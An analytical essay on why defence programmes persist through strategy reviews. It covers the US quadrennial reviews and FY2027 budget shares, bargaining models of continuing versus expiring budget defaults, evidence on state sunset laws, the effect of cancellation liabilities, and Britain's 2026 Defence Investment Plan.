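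One of the three, the F/A-22 (later the F-22), did lose money, but through the ordinary budget rather than the review. In December 2004, before officials had done much analysis for the review, the Pentagon cut $55 billion from its spending plans. According to *Four in a Row* (2005), an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial sympathetic to the Air Force, the service wanted to keep 381 of the aircraft. In return, it announced plans to cut its fighter force by a quarter, agreed to lose another 10,000 active-duty troops, and was willing to give up about 600 of a planned 1,800 F-35s. The Pentagon still cut 100 F/A-22s and $10 billion from the programme. Existing programmes were not equally safe in the bargaining, since the Air Force was prepared to cut other forces and aircraft to protect the F/A-22.

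Robert Gates, who followed Rumsfeld as Defense Secretary, finally ended the F-22 programme in 2009. He also cancelled a presidential helicopter programme and restructured the Army's Future Combat System, which he later ended. He made these decisions well before work on the 2010 review peaked. Some observers say he acted then partly because he knew that a review was a poor forum for such decisions.

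The timing of these cancellations is suggestive, but there are few cases. If a review takes up about one year in four and cancellations fall at random, three separate decisions (on the Crusader, the Comanche, and Gates's group in 2009) would all fall outside review years about 42 percent of the time (0.75³ = 0.42). Cohen's broader finding that few major decisions to start or cancel programmes came during reviews is stronger evidence, though he supports it with examples rather than a full count.

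A review can also lead to decisions that are not part of it. Rumsfeld cancelled the Crusader about eight months after the 2001 review, whose main theme weighed against the programme. Both the Crusader and the Comanche lost their funding within four years of that review, so they would count as programmes that did not persist if measured over the whole cycle. It is unclear from the record whether the review contributed to these decisions or Rumsfeld would have made them anyway.

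Programmes and their funding persisted through the reviews, but the evidence does not show that the reviews caused this. Budget shares would stay flat whether reviews had no effect or every service used them to defend its share. The best sign that the review process itself protects programmes is that Gates avoided it. But he made large cuts in the year before a review was due, so the review cycle cannot have protected programmes very well. The view that reviews merely fail to stop programmes fits these cases best.

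### The strategies of 2018, 2022 and 2026

The 2018 and 2022 strategies, which replaced the quadrennial reviews, offer a further test because they made China the main concern, which should have favoured ships and aircraft over ground forces. Beaver argues that it did in *A Conservative Defense Budget*, a chapter published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He rejects the idea of equal shares among the services and says that the Navy and Air Force have gained in recent years while the Army's budget has stagnated. Heritage wants the Pentagon to buy more ships and aircraft, so it has an interest in presenting the shift as settled strategy.

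His figures for fiscal year 2024 show that the three shares were no longer equal, with the Army at about 23 percent of the total and the Navy and Air Force departments at 29 percent each. The table continues the comparison with shares calculated from the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), which the Pentagon issued under its new name, the Department of War. Congress votes discretionary money through the annual appropriations acts, while mandatory money comes from separate legislation. The defence-wide column covers agencies outside the three departments.

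| Fiscal year and type of money | Army | Navy | Air Force | Defence-wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, discretionary | 22.3% | 30.3% | 30.5% | 16.9% |
| 2026 enacted, discretionary | 22.6% | 29.7% | 30.3% | 17.5% |
| 2027 requested, discretionary | 19.5% | 30.8% | 33.0% | 16.7% |
| 2026 enacted, with mandatory | 20.2% | 30.1% | 29.0% | 20.7% |
| 2027 requested, with mandatory | 17.4% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 29.6% |

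The division of discretionary money hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The 2027 request, the first after the January 2026 strategy, would change it more, raising the share for research and procurement from 36 percent in 2026 to 43 percent. This would break the pattern that Whitley and colleagues found after 2018, when the balance between running costs and modernisation stayed nearly the same.

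The Army would get more money but a smaller share of the total. Its discretionary budget would rise by $21 billion, or 11 percent, while the Navy's would rise by 33 percent and the Air Force's by 40 percent. If the total had stayed at its 2026 level, a 19.5 percent share would have meant cutting the Army's budget by about $26 billion, and Odierno's successors would have had good reason to oppose the cut. A bigger total let the administration favour some services without cutting any service's budget, much as Reagan's build-up had. This fits the two-level model well, but it also makes the request a weak test of whether a strategy can take money from an established programme.

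The new priorities depend even more on money from outside the normal budget. The request includes $350 billion in mandatory funds, of which $245 billion would go to defence-wide accounts. It assigns $46 billion to computing infrastructure and other investments for artificial intelligence, and about $54 billion to drones and defences against them. The total depends on Congress passing a separate law, which could need only a simple majority, according to Janes, a defence publisher. If that law fails, the established programmes will still be in the ordinary budget, and many of the new ones will have to compete with them for money there.

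It is also uncertain how much of the shift is due to the 2026 strategy. The Department of the Air Force (2026) told Congress that its request focused especially on that document. But a department that wants more money has an incentive to cite the current strategy, and the services normally draft their proposals long before January, when this strategy appeared. The Department of Defense (2025) had already used interim strategic guidance to justify a mandatory request of $113.3 billion for fiscal year 2026. Spending had begun to shift before the formal strategy was ready, as Cohen would have predicted.

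The shares should be interpreted carefully because the Air Force department includes the Space Force, whose request is 124 percent higher than its 2026 request. Much of the department's growth therefore has little to do with aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare* notes that the department's total also includes "pass-through" money, which it does not spend on its own forces.

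The forces have changed much less than the budget. The Department of War plans for 31 active Army combat brigades, 11 carrier strike groups and 21 active Marine infantry battalions in 2027, the same numbers as in 2025 and 2026. It also wants 469,000 active soldiers, up from an authorised 454,000 in 2026 and more than the 2014 review had planned, even though the main external concern of the strategy published in January is a largely maritime contest with China. That strategy could hardly have changed a fleet by the following year, so these figures will be a fairer test around 2030.

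### The forecasting record

Cohen sees some merit in the bias towards existing plans. He argues that if planners cannot foresee the next war, redesigning the armed forces around a forecast may do more harm than making small adjustments. To test the forecasts, he collected 66 predictions from the reviews between 1993 and 2014 and judged each after five years, unless the review had given another date. Forty proved true, 12 partly true and 8 false, and it was too early to judge the other 6.

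Of the 60 predictions that he could judge, two-thirds were true, but many of them were safe. The 1993 review, for example, predicted "many occasions when we are asked to intervene with military force overseas". Others were bolder, such as the 1997 panel's correct forecast that China would become a major power. The same panel wrongly expected the two Koreas to be reconciled by 2020.

The scoring is also debatable. Cohen treats the rise of the Islamic State as confirming one statement about al-Qaeda in the 2012 guidance and refuting another. His appendix lists eight more predictions, from a 1988 commission, that are not included in the total of 66. Four of the eight were false, and three of those four concerned the Soviet Union, which collapsed soon afterwards. Forecasts of this kind seem to be most accurate while existing trends continue, when a government least needs a new strategy.

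The more serious problem is that the reviews mostly did not mention the events that later determined where American forces fought, including the 11 September attacks, the insurgency in Iraq and the rise of the Islamic State. Gates said of American efforts to predict the next military engagement, "We have never once gotten it right." The 1997 review warned that terrorists would threaten American citizens, which Cohen counts as a success, but such a general warning gave planners little help in preparing for two long ground wars.

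Cohen therefore favours a balanced force that can do many things reasonably well and changes gradually as trends become clear. His example is the 2001 review. If Rumsfeld had fully carried out its vision of much smaller land forces, the United States would probably have found the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan even harder. Resistance to the review helped to keep soldiers whom the country soon needed.

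### Small changes or uncommitted money

The poor forecasting record is a good reason not to bet heavily on one future, but a weaker reason to keep existing programmes, because each of them also began as a bet, usually on an older forecast. Uncertainty about the next war did not make the Crusader more useful. A government could respond to that uncertainty by leaving some money uncommitted until it knows more.

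An example shows when each response makes sense. Suppose a government has one budget to spend and is equally likely to face need A or need B. The existing programme is worth 120 if A arises and 40 if B does, while a new programme is worth 40 if A arises and 120 if B does. The government can also wait to see which need arises and then buy the right programme, but the delay reduces that programme's value by a fifth.

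| Choice | Need A arises | Need B arises | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing programme | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Switch to the new programme | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Divide the money equally | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Wait, then buy | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Dividing the money removes the worst outcome but does not raise the average. Waiting raises the average because the government can use what it has learned. This advantage disappears if delay destroys at least a third of the value, since waiting is then worth no more than 80. It also disappears if the government is at least 70 percent sure that A will arise, since the existing programme is then worth at least 96 on average.

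The balanced force that Cohen recommends resembles the equal division. Small changes can reach it only if the current plan is already nearly balanced. If nearly all the money is in a programme for need A, moving two or three percent a year will leave the government badly unprepared for need B for a long time.

Waiting is more practical when money can quickly produce something useful. Soon after a shock, a government can order more drones of a type already in production, but it cannot buy a trained division or a submarine in a few months. For forces that are slow to build, spare units are a better reserve than spare cash. Cohen advises the Pentagon to build extra capacity into its plans because events seldom match them. His evidence therefore supports reserves of some kind at least as well as it supports small changes.

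In an article based on 23 interviews about the quadrennial reviews, Tama writes that an open process with many participants wins support for the result, while a smaller, more private one is more likely to depart from existing plans. He suggests choosing between them partly according to whether the security environment is stable or changing. He also cites Paul Davis, who argues for experimentation over consensus when conditions change dramatically. Experiments need some money that is not already committed to established programmes.

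But a reserve is hard to defend in the kind of bargaining that Cohen describes. The Army had Odierno to speak for its soldiers, and the Air Force gave up a great deal for the F/A-22. No service defends uncommitted money, and any service short of funds can suggest a use for it. Unless a rule agreed in advance protects the reserve, the services will probably spend it before the shock arrives.

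## What happens when the legislature does not decide

A default rule often protects an established programme when the legislature cannot agree on any change, but a reserve of uncommitted money lacks this protection. Depending on the rule, the programme either continues until the legislature repeals it or ends unless the legislature renews it. Fagan (2013), in *After the sunset*, treats this as the difference between permanent and temporary legislation.

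When the legislature does not decide, some policies continue and others lapse. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) reports that more than half of the US federal budget continues by default, including state pensions and health insurance for older people. About a third needs fresh approval and falls to zero without it. British income tax also lapses unless Parliament renews it each year. Most policies, however, have no expiry date.

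A sunset clause applies the second rule to a law by setting a date on which the law expires unless the legislature renews it. The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes these clauses from general sunset laws, which require a legislature to review and reauthorise many agencies or programmes in turn. In Texas, for example, each agency due for review first evaluates itself. The staff of a sunset commission then analyse its performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings.

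American defence programmes formally fall under the second rule, since Congress has to vote their funding every year, but in practice they come closer to the first. One appropriations act covers thousands of programmes, so a legislator who wanted to end a single aircraft project would have to hold up funding for all the others. If Congress misses the deadline, a continuing resolution normally keeps existing programmes running at about last year's rate, and under incremental budgeting the next request starts from that figure.

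### A programme that neither side wants this year

Suppose two legislators, A and B, must both agree to any change in a programme. The programme's value to each of them, after costs, depends on how serious the threat is.

| Threat | Chance next year | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.25 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 1 | −1 |
| Low | 0.25 | −0.2 | −2 |

The programme is already running, the threat is low this year, and A and B each care as much about next year as about this year. Both would be better off this year without the programme.

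Programmes continue by default in the first version of the example. If A and B keep the programme this year, it will also run next year if the threat is high, because both will want it, or medium, because A will block B's attempt to end it. They will agree to end it only if the threat is low again. Over the two years, A expects a total of −0.2 + (0.25 × 3) + (0.5 × 1) = 1.05.

If A and B end the programme this year, they will restart it next year if the threat is high, but B will refuse if it is medium. A's expected payoff is then 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Keeping the programme is worth 0.3 more to A, so A refuses to end it, even though both would prefer to end it if they considered only this year.

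B expects −2.25 if the programme continues and 0.25 if it ends, so continuing it leaves A 0.3 better off and B 2.5 worse off. B could offer to support the programme next year under a medium threat if A agrees to end it now, but B would have no reason to keep that promise then.

Now suppose the programme expires each year unless both renew it. Keeping it this year no longer helps A next year, so A compares −0.2 with zero and lets it end, as B does. A may lose out next year, when there is an even chance of a medium threat. The programme would then be worth 1 to A, but B would refuse to renew it. With these figures, B's saving offsets A's loss. If the programme were worth 2 to A under a medium threat, the expiry rule would leave a worthwhile programme unfunded half the time.

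A periodic review that leaves the default alone does not alter A's calculation by showing that the threat is low and the programme is poor value this year, because A has already counted that loss of 0.2. A is protecting the programme for the medium-threat case, the only one in which this year's decision affects next year's outcome. The advantage of keeping it is the chance of a medium threat minus 0.2, so a review would change A's vote only if it lowered A's estimate of that chance from 50 percent to below 20 percent.

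Continuing programmes by default can also stop a useful one from starting. Suppose the threat is high this year, no programme exists, and the programme is worth only 0.4 to B under a high threat. Starting it would give B 0.4 now and another 0.1 on average from the chance of a high threat next year. But there is also an even chance that next year's threat is medium, in which case B would lose 1 because A would not let the programme end. B therefore expects 0 from starting now and 0.1 from waiting a year, so it refuses, although both A and B would gain from the programme this year. B would agree if the programme expired after one year.

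### What Dziuda and Loeper prove

Dziuda and Loeper describe the same problem in public spending. All parties may favour higher spending in a recession, but fiscal conservatives may resist it because they expect their opponents to veto a return to lower spending later. Their opponents may refuse cuts in a boom because they expect the conservatives to veto a later increase.

Their basic model has two players, two policies called L and R, and no final period. The policy changes only if both players agree, and whichever policy is in force becomes the default for the next period. In each period, player k receives θₖ if R is in force and −θₖ if L is, so a positive θₖ means that she currently prefers R. Preferences change at random, but one player's θ is always at least as high as the other's.

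Player k votes for R when θₖ is greater than a cutoff:

cₖ = (δ / 2) × [Vₖ(L) − Vₖ(R)]

Here δ is the weight she gives to the next period, and Vₖ(L) and Vₖ(R) are what she expects in future if L or R is the next default. If the default were fixed in advance, today's vote could not affect it, so the cutoff would be zero and she would vote for whichever policy she currently preferred. When today's policy becomes the next default, she accepts a worse policy now to start from a better position later.

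Dziuda and Loeper prove that under these conditions the two players vote for opposite policies more often than they would with a fixed default. The default has an effect only when the players disagree, so the direction of a player's bias depends on what she expects to want in those cases, which can differ from what she wants on average.

In one of their numerical examples, both players prefer R on average, the first by 1 and the second by 0.01. Each period, a shock drawn from a standard normal distribution shifts both preferences by the same amount. Both players give the next period 95 percent of the weight of the present one. The first player votes for R until her preference falls below −1.25, while the second does not vote for R until his rises above 0.8. Their current preferences conflict about 34 percent of the time, but they vote for opposite policies 77 percent of the time.

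The gap is so large because the two biases reinforce each other. A player who expects more disagreement also expects the default to last longer, so she defends her preferred default more stubbornly, and the other player does the same. If the players are polarised and patient enough, policy stops responding to events altogether. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) add that this can happen even between players with very similar preferences, if they are patient enough. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), a related model of lawmaking, finds that the polarising effect is stronger when the policy environment is more volatile and when the institution requires more consensus. If that is right, continuing defaults do the most damage where conditions change fastest.

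In the 2011 model, the bias disappears if one voter can settle every question, as the median member can in a single chamber that votes by simple majority. Few national legislatures work this way, because a second chamber or a presidential veto usually means that two people with different views must both agree.

Special protection for a policy can have the opposite of its intended effect. In another of the 2011 examples, a simple majority of three voters can adopt R, but only a unanimous vote can drop it. If everybody voted on current preferences, this rule would reduce the share of periods under L from 69 percent to 55 percent. But voters who might later want to leave R become reluctant to adopt it, and L prevails more than 99.9 percent of the time. The parameters were chosen to illustrate the effect, so its size means little outside the example. Still, a legislature that makes programmes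 very hard to cancel should expect more resistance to starting them.

The case for expiry dates is weaker than the case against continuing defaults. Dziuda and Loeper prove that some fixed default gives the two players a combined payoff at least as high as a continuing default does, provided that the fixed default can differ between recurring conditions, such as boom and recession. A sunset clause sets the default at zero in all conditions, which may be the wrong level. If the fixed default must be the same in all conditions, a continuing default is sometimes better. Its advantage was small in their example, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that it generally is.

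### Why some programmes should continue by default

Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) take a more favourable view of continuing programmes in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*. In their model, two parties repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good, which benefits both, and private transfers. Spending on the public good is higher under a rule that continues it until the parties change it than under one that lets it lapse each period. Both parties can also expect to be better off under the continuing rule if they are patient, are not too polarised, and do not expect either party to hold power for long.

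The result depends on the bargaining position of the party out of power. Andrews (2014), in an article for Stanford's business school, explains that a party with a guaranteed programme can turn down a bad offer, so the governing party has to give it something in return for a change. Often the cheapest concession is spending on something that both sides value. If funding defaults to zero, opponents of a programme can hold out for no spending at all.

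Bowen, Chen and Eraslan assume a stable environment, but *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) lets the value of the public good change between two periods. In each period, one party is chosen at random to make a proposal, which passes only if the other party accepts it. If all spending expires, the amount depends on who happens to be in power, which the paper calls political risk. If all spending continues, the parties may be unable to adjust it when needs change, which the paper calls gridlock. Even when they agree exactly on the right amount for the first period, they may choose a different one, because each is protecting its position in the second.

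Their answer is to combine the two rules. Suppose a programme needs 100 this year, and 60 would be a reasonable compromise next year. The parties can create a continuing programme of 60 and add a one-year supplement of 40. Next year the supplement lapses, and the 60 continues unless both parties agree to change it. This avoids both political risk and gridlock if the programme's value falls over time.

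If the programme's value may rise, the parties also need a way to cut it temporarily without changing next year's default. This solves the problem between A and B. Suppose they suspend the programme while the threat is low, and it restarts automatically next year unless both agree to end it. A loses nothing this year and keeps the advantage of the default.

| Arrangement | A expects | B expects | Total |
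|---|---|---|---|
| Programme continues by default, and A blocks an ending | 1.05 | −2.25 | −1.20 |
| Programme expires each year | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| One-year suspension with automatic restart | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 |

Both legislators prefer suspending the programme to keeping it running, so they could agree to suspend it. B would do better under annual expiry, but A would not give up the existing rule for that. This could explain why a legislature finds it easier to pause a programme than to give it an expiry date.

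A pause is practical only if the programme can stop and restart cheaply. A training grant might survive a year without money, but a shipyard would lose workers it could not quickly replace. The models of Dziuda and Loeper and of Bowen and colleagues leave out these costs and treat each party as a single decision-maker. The models are therefore more useful for explaining why legislators block sensible changes than for predicting how often they do so.

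When there are more than two periods, a simple mixture of continuing and one-year money is no longer enough, and Bowen and colleagues recommend sunset clauses with carefully chosen dates. When nobody knows how needs will change, they favour spending rules tied to conditions. American unemployment insurance already has such a rule, which can add weeks of benefits in a recession without a new vote. Unemployment is easy to measure, but legislators would probably argue about whether a military threat had moved from medium to low.

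### How often Congress ends programmes

Federal programmes do end, even without expiry dates. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) traced 2,059 American domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003 and found that a programme's survival depended strongly on how the partisan make-up of the current Congress compared with that of the Congress that created it. A programme was at greater risk once its original coalition had lost seats.

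This finding fits the bargaining models, in which a programme that continues by default survives until enough legislators vote to end it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the default rule, because the study compared different Congresses rather than otherwise similar programmes with different defaults. Counts of this kind also depend on how researchers treat programmes that merge or change names, since the activity may continue after the original name disappears. Domestic grants may also be easier to end than weapons programmes, which a military service and a manufacturer usually defend.

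Congress has protected some weapons against the wishes of the services that operate them. In the budget request that accompanied the 2014 defence review, the Air Force proposed to retire all its A-10s, attack aircraft from the 1970s that support troops on the ground. Congress barred this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2015. In 2012, the Navy asked to retire seven cruisers earlier than planned, and Congress provided money to keep them. When the Navy then proposed to take 11 cruisers out of service for modernisation, Congress limited it to two a year.

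In these cases Congress did decide. Without new legislation, the services could have carried out much of what they proposed, so supporters of the aircraft and ships had to win a vote to save them. An expiry date would probably have made little difference, because the same majority could have voted for renewal. Default rules matter most for programmes that have enough support to block repeal but not enough to win a new vote. The A-10 and the cruisers are well known because Congress intervened, so they are weak evidence of how often it lets a retirement go ahead.

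### The record of state sunset laws

American states have tried the opposite default, in which agencies, boards or similar bodies end automatically unless the legislature acts. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, and Dziuda and Loeper cite a count of 24 states with such laws. The economist Ryan Quandt and Tanner Jones tested the effect of these laws on state economies between 1963 and 2022, and Quandt summarises the results for the Archbridge Institute.

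They used two methods. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a state's output after it adopts a law with the change over the same period in states that have not adopted one. The synthetic control method uses a weighted mix of states that resembled the adopter beforehand to estimate what would have happened without the law.

Within ten years, states that adopted sunset laws had real output per person about 27 percent, or roughly $9,000, higher on average. The gains tended to taper off after about five years. The Cicero Institute, which employs Quandt, breaks the results down by type of law in *New Research*.

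| Type of law | Estimated effect on output per person |
|---|---|
| Agency-based: agencies expire unless renewed | About 27 to 60 percent higher over time |
| Rule-based: regulations expire unless renewed | About $3,000 higher in Tennessee; positive but inconclusive in New Hampshire and Utah |
| Executive-led: the executive resets the regulations | Too early to judge in Idaho, the only case named |

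Quandt and Jones explain the pattern as a one-time effect. The first reviews removed low-value agencies or made them reorganise, so later reviews had less to remove, and the surviving agencies had learned how to pass. Tennessee has an unusually strict law, under which regulations expire within a year of taking effect unless the legislature renews them. The state also reviews the agencies themselves.

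The average effect, a gain of 27 percent in ten years, is too large to accept without question. It means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year. State agencies and boards affect the rest of the economy, but it is hard to see how reviewing them could have raised growth by so much. Quandt reports that some groups of adopting states had small or even negative effects, and that the average became meaningfully smaller when he and Jones excluded states without a good match. Many states adopted their laws in the late 1970s, when changes in energy prices were helping some state economies and hurting others, so the estimates may include effects of the oil market. The Tennessee result comes from a single state and could reflect anything else that changed there after 1991.

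The study measures output per person, which does not show whether agencies closed, shrank or passed their reviews, so it cannot establish whether expiry reduced lock-in. The Cicero Institute also campaigns for state policy reforms and has an interest in the result. Quandt and Jones (2026) published the data and code for *An Iridescent Sunset* in April, so other researchers can check how much the result depends on the choice of comparison states. Until they do, the evidence for a short-lived benefit from strict laws is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its size.

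### Do expiry dates make laws easier to pass?

In the bargaining models, an expiry date can persuade a doubtful legislator to support a programme. Legislator B would reject a programme that continued by default but accept one that lasted a year. Researchers have also suggested that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. But these bills may differ from others in many ways, so the clause may not be why they pass.

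Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested the idea in a randomised experiment with 1,639 American adults in the autumn of 2019. Each participant read about one proposed law and rated their support for it. The law addressed either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It had no sunset clause, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation of the results, and its content was liberal, conservative or neutral.

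Sunset clauses raised support for conservative laws but not for liberal ones, and did not raise support overall. The difference arose mainly because liberals became more willing to accept conservative proposals, while conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres suggest that this could slowly make legislation more conservative if members of Congress react the same way.

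That goes well beyond the experiment. Each of the 18 combinations of clause, topic and political content had about 91 people on average, and the comparison between liberals and conservatives uses even smaller groups. Liberals may have cared more about reducing overdoses and improving the health of poor people, which would make them more willing to try any law with those aims. The survey also took place under a Republican president, when liberals may have expected to compromise. Underhill and Ayres offer their explanations as ideas for further testing.

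The overall result is still a reason not to assume that an expiry date will win over opponents. It does not refute the bargaining models, because members of the public only give an opinion, while a legislator who will have to negotiate again next year has a much stronger reason to care about the default.

### If the legislature always renews

Critics object that legislators routinely renew most temporary laws, so the expiry date affects only the paperwork. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers the better information or greater flexibility that supporters promise. Quandt accepts part of this criticism, warning that expiry dates become symbolic without a credible threat of termination.

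In the United States, for example, 23 sections of the 2017 tax act that lowered individual income taxes were due to expire in December 2025, according to Underhill and Ayres. The expiry dates reduced the act's projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Budget watchdogs complained that this hid the true cost, since a later Congress would probably extend the cuts. Congress made most of them permanent in July 2025.

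Defenders of sunset review reply that a renewed agency may still have changed in real ways. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool. A state legislature normally has to pass a law to rein in an agency, and the governor may veto it. If the agency will expire unless it is renewed, the legislature can demand changes in return for renewal, and the agency has reason to take the demand seriously.

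In the example of A and B, B would refuse to renew the full programme under a medium threat. Suppose a version half the size would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.1 to B. Both would vote for it, and the official record would show a renewal. Counting terminations would miss that expiry had halved the programme. A better test would compare a programme's size, purpose and rules before and after each renewal date with those of similar programmes that had no such date. Neither Quandt and Jones nor Underhill and Ayres made this comparison.

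The reply is convincing only if the legislature can tolerate a lapse. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy itself than on whether key legislators would accept the permanent policy that would return without it. In 2025, letting the tax cuts expire would have raised taxes for millions of households, which few members of Congress wanted. Their predecessors had made renewal nearly certain by choosing such an unpopular alternative.

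An expiry date forces a vote but provides no evidence of whether the programme works. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes periodic checks of whether major regulations have delivered their expected benefits, and a pilot study to test whether the checks are worthwhile. Texas already combines an expiry date with an independent analysis. In the worked example, A and B knew the exact value of the programme, so the default was the only obstacle. Real legislators may need both a review to identify weak programmes and a default that lets those programmes end.

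In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) concludes that temporary laws should be the rule in certain well-defined areas and warns that they have a political dark side. For defence, the scope of an expiry clause matters as much as its subject area. Congress could let one aircraft project lapse while the two parties argued about it, but it could not let the whole defence budget lapse. If everything expired on one date, Congress would therefore have to renew the weak programmes along with the strong ones.

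## How contracts and inherited commitments narrow the choice

When a legislature lets a programme lapse, the government still has to honour the contracts it has signed. It must pay suppliers for the work they have done and often compensate them for cancelled work. These inherited commitments, which also include liabilities and promises from earlier decisions, build up between reviews because ministries keep signing contracts. By the next review, much less of the budget may be open to change than its size suggests.

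### What it costs to stop

Suppose a government is building something that will be worth £3.2 billion once finished. Finishing it will cost another £4 billion, but the government would owe £1.5 billion of that even if it cancelled. The avoidable cost is therefore £2.5 billion, and continuing yields a net benefit of £0.7 billion. An alternative that does the same job is worth £3 billion and costs £2 billion, so switching yields £1 billion and the government should cancel.

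Suppose that, shortly before a review, the programme's managers sign a further contract that raises the sum owed on cancellation to £2.3 billion. Finishing still costs £4 billion, but only £1.7 billion of that is now avoidable. Continuing now yields 1.5 and ranks higher, although neither option has improved. The last two columns of the table cover everything the government still has to pay, including the sum owed on cancellation.

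| Owed on cancellation (£bn) | Continuing, avoidable costs | Switching, avoidable costs | Continuing, all payments | Switching, all payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.8 | −1.3 |

Once all payments are included, continuing leaves the government £0.8 billion worse off with or without the new contract. The contract has only made switching more expensive. The smallest loss available to the government has risen from £0.5 billion to £0.8 billion, so signing cost it £0.3 billion. Yet any later review that calculates correctly will find that the programme is worth finishing, because switching would now lose more.

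In general, let V be the value of the finished programme, C the remaining cost, P the sum owed on cancellation and N the net value of the best alternative. The government should continue if V − (C − P) is greater than N. Each extra pound in P raises the value of continuing, relative to cancelling, by a pound. In this example, continuing becomes the better choice when P exceeds £1.8 billion.

Suppliers often charge less for a firm order, and a discount of more than £0.3 billion would have made this contract worthwhile. But a manager who fears the next review also has a reason to sign early, and outsiders may find it hard to tell why the manager signed.

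### Why this differs from the sunk-cost error

The sunk-cost error is to continue a programme because of the money already spent on it. Suppose the government in the example has spent £5 billion so far and would owe £1.5 billion if it cancelled. Under the avoidable-cost test, which ignores the £5 billion, switching would be better by £0.3 billion. A minister who continued the programme so as not to waste the £5 billion would be making the sunk-cost error.

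If the government still owes £2.3 billion and must pay it whether a programme continues or not, that sum should not count against the programme. A minister who continues in that position is not making a mistake, although the government may have made one earlier when it signed the contract.

Even a review that used better analysis to correct the sunk-cost error would keep the programme, because the cancellation charge would remain. To keep the choice open, a government has to control what its ministries sign before the review begins.

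### Gaps and jobs

Stopping a programme can do harm that the contract does not account for. If old equipment is retired before its replacement arrives, the armed forces have to manage without either. In the example, switching was better by only £0.3 billion when the government owed £1.5 billion, so a gap that did more than £0.3 billion of harm would reverse the decision. Dorman (2026) argues in *Will Britain face up to its huge new defence bill?* that cancelling large British projects saves money but leaves the capability gaps in place.

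A senior officer told a Public Accounts Committee hearing on 16 July, *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan* (2026), that the British navy planned to retire its old Type 23 frigates one at a time as new Type 26s came into service. This avoids a gap in fleet numbers, but if the new ships are late, the navy must keep paying for old ones that are increasingly expensive to maintain.

Jobs can also influence the decision in favour of continuing a programme. They count as a benefit of continuing only if they would not exist under the alternative, which would employ people too. But the current workers, their employer and their member of parliament know whose jobs depend on the existing programme, while nobody yet knows who would work on the alternative. Ron Smith, an economist writing for the Economics Observatory (2026), says that older British weapons have "established constituencies"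 of this kind.

Britain has made jobs part of its formal assessment of defence investments. For *The Defence Investment Plan*, officials judged each investment against five growth criteria agreed with the Treasury, including skills and the effect on regional economies. The government expects defence investment to support nearly 60,000 more jobs in 2029/30 than in 2023/24, though it published that estimate before publishing the method behind it. Chatham House's *Will the UK’s Defence Investment Plan finally be honest about Britain’s defence?* (2026) describes the evidence for the economic benefits of defence industry spending as weak.

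### From the British review to the plan

The British government commissioned its Strategic Defence Review in July 2024 from three outsiders: Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary and head of NATO; General Sir Richard Barrons; and Fiona Hill, a former White House adviser. They published it on 2 June 2025 with 62 recommendations, all of which the government endorsed. Because the reviewers did not have to implement the recommendations, they could avoid some of the bargaining that Cohen found inside American reviews, but the government spent the following year bargaining over the money.

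Sources disagree about how much the review's authors knew about the budget. Smith writes that nobody told them what it was. But the House of Lords Library (2026) quotes their instructions, which required proposals to be affordable "within the trajectory to 2.5%" of national income. Both accounts could be true if the authors knew the intended share of national income but had no cash total for each year. According to RUSI's *The Curious Case of the Delayed Investment Plan* (2026), the review team claimed to have estimated costs, but the published review gave neither a total nor a timetable.

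The government had promised an investment plan for autumn 2025. But Smith reports that the Treasury said the country could afford only £10 billion of the extra £28 billion the Ministry of Defence wanted. On 11 June 2026 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and the armed forces minister, Al Carns, resigned over the draft. The final plan appeared on 30 June with £15 billion extra, closer to the Treasury's figure than the ministry's.

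Jeremy Pocklington, the ministry's most senior civil servant, told the Public Accounts Committee that the £15 billion was "spending power", of which £11.6 billion was additional cash. The committee's chair said that £6.8 billion still had to come from cuts in other departments and £4.7 billion from the autumn budget. Together, those sums account for nearly all the additional cash. Pocklington replied that the Treasury had already given the ministry permission to spend the money, so finding it was the Treasury's responsibility.

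The plan also relies on £10.7 billion of efficiency savings over four years. Pocklington described this as about 5 percent of the £298 billion total, but it is 3.6 percent. According to the plan's annex, only about £2.4 billion comes from measures that the ministry classes as highly mature, meaning it has delivered them or is about to start. If the rest failed, the ministry would lose more than £8 billion, over half of what it gained from the settlement. Chatham House reports that officials and service chiefs responded to earlier shortfalls by promising savings that never appeared.

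### Nuclear weapons, Ajax and the new fighter

*The Defence Investment Plan* allocates £63.6 billion of its £297.7 billion to nuclear spending, or 21 percent, excluding most staff costs. That is over £20 billion more than in the previous four years, and nuclear spending could reach a quarter of the budget. The government has ring-fenced the money since 2023, so growth in the nuclear programme puts pressure on the rest of the defence budget.

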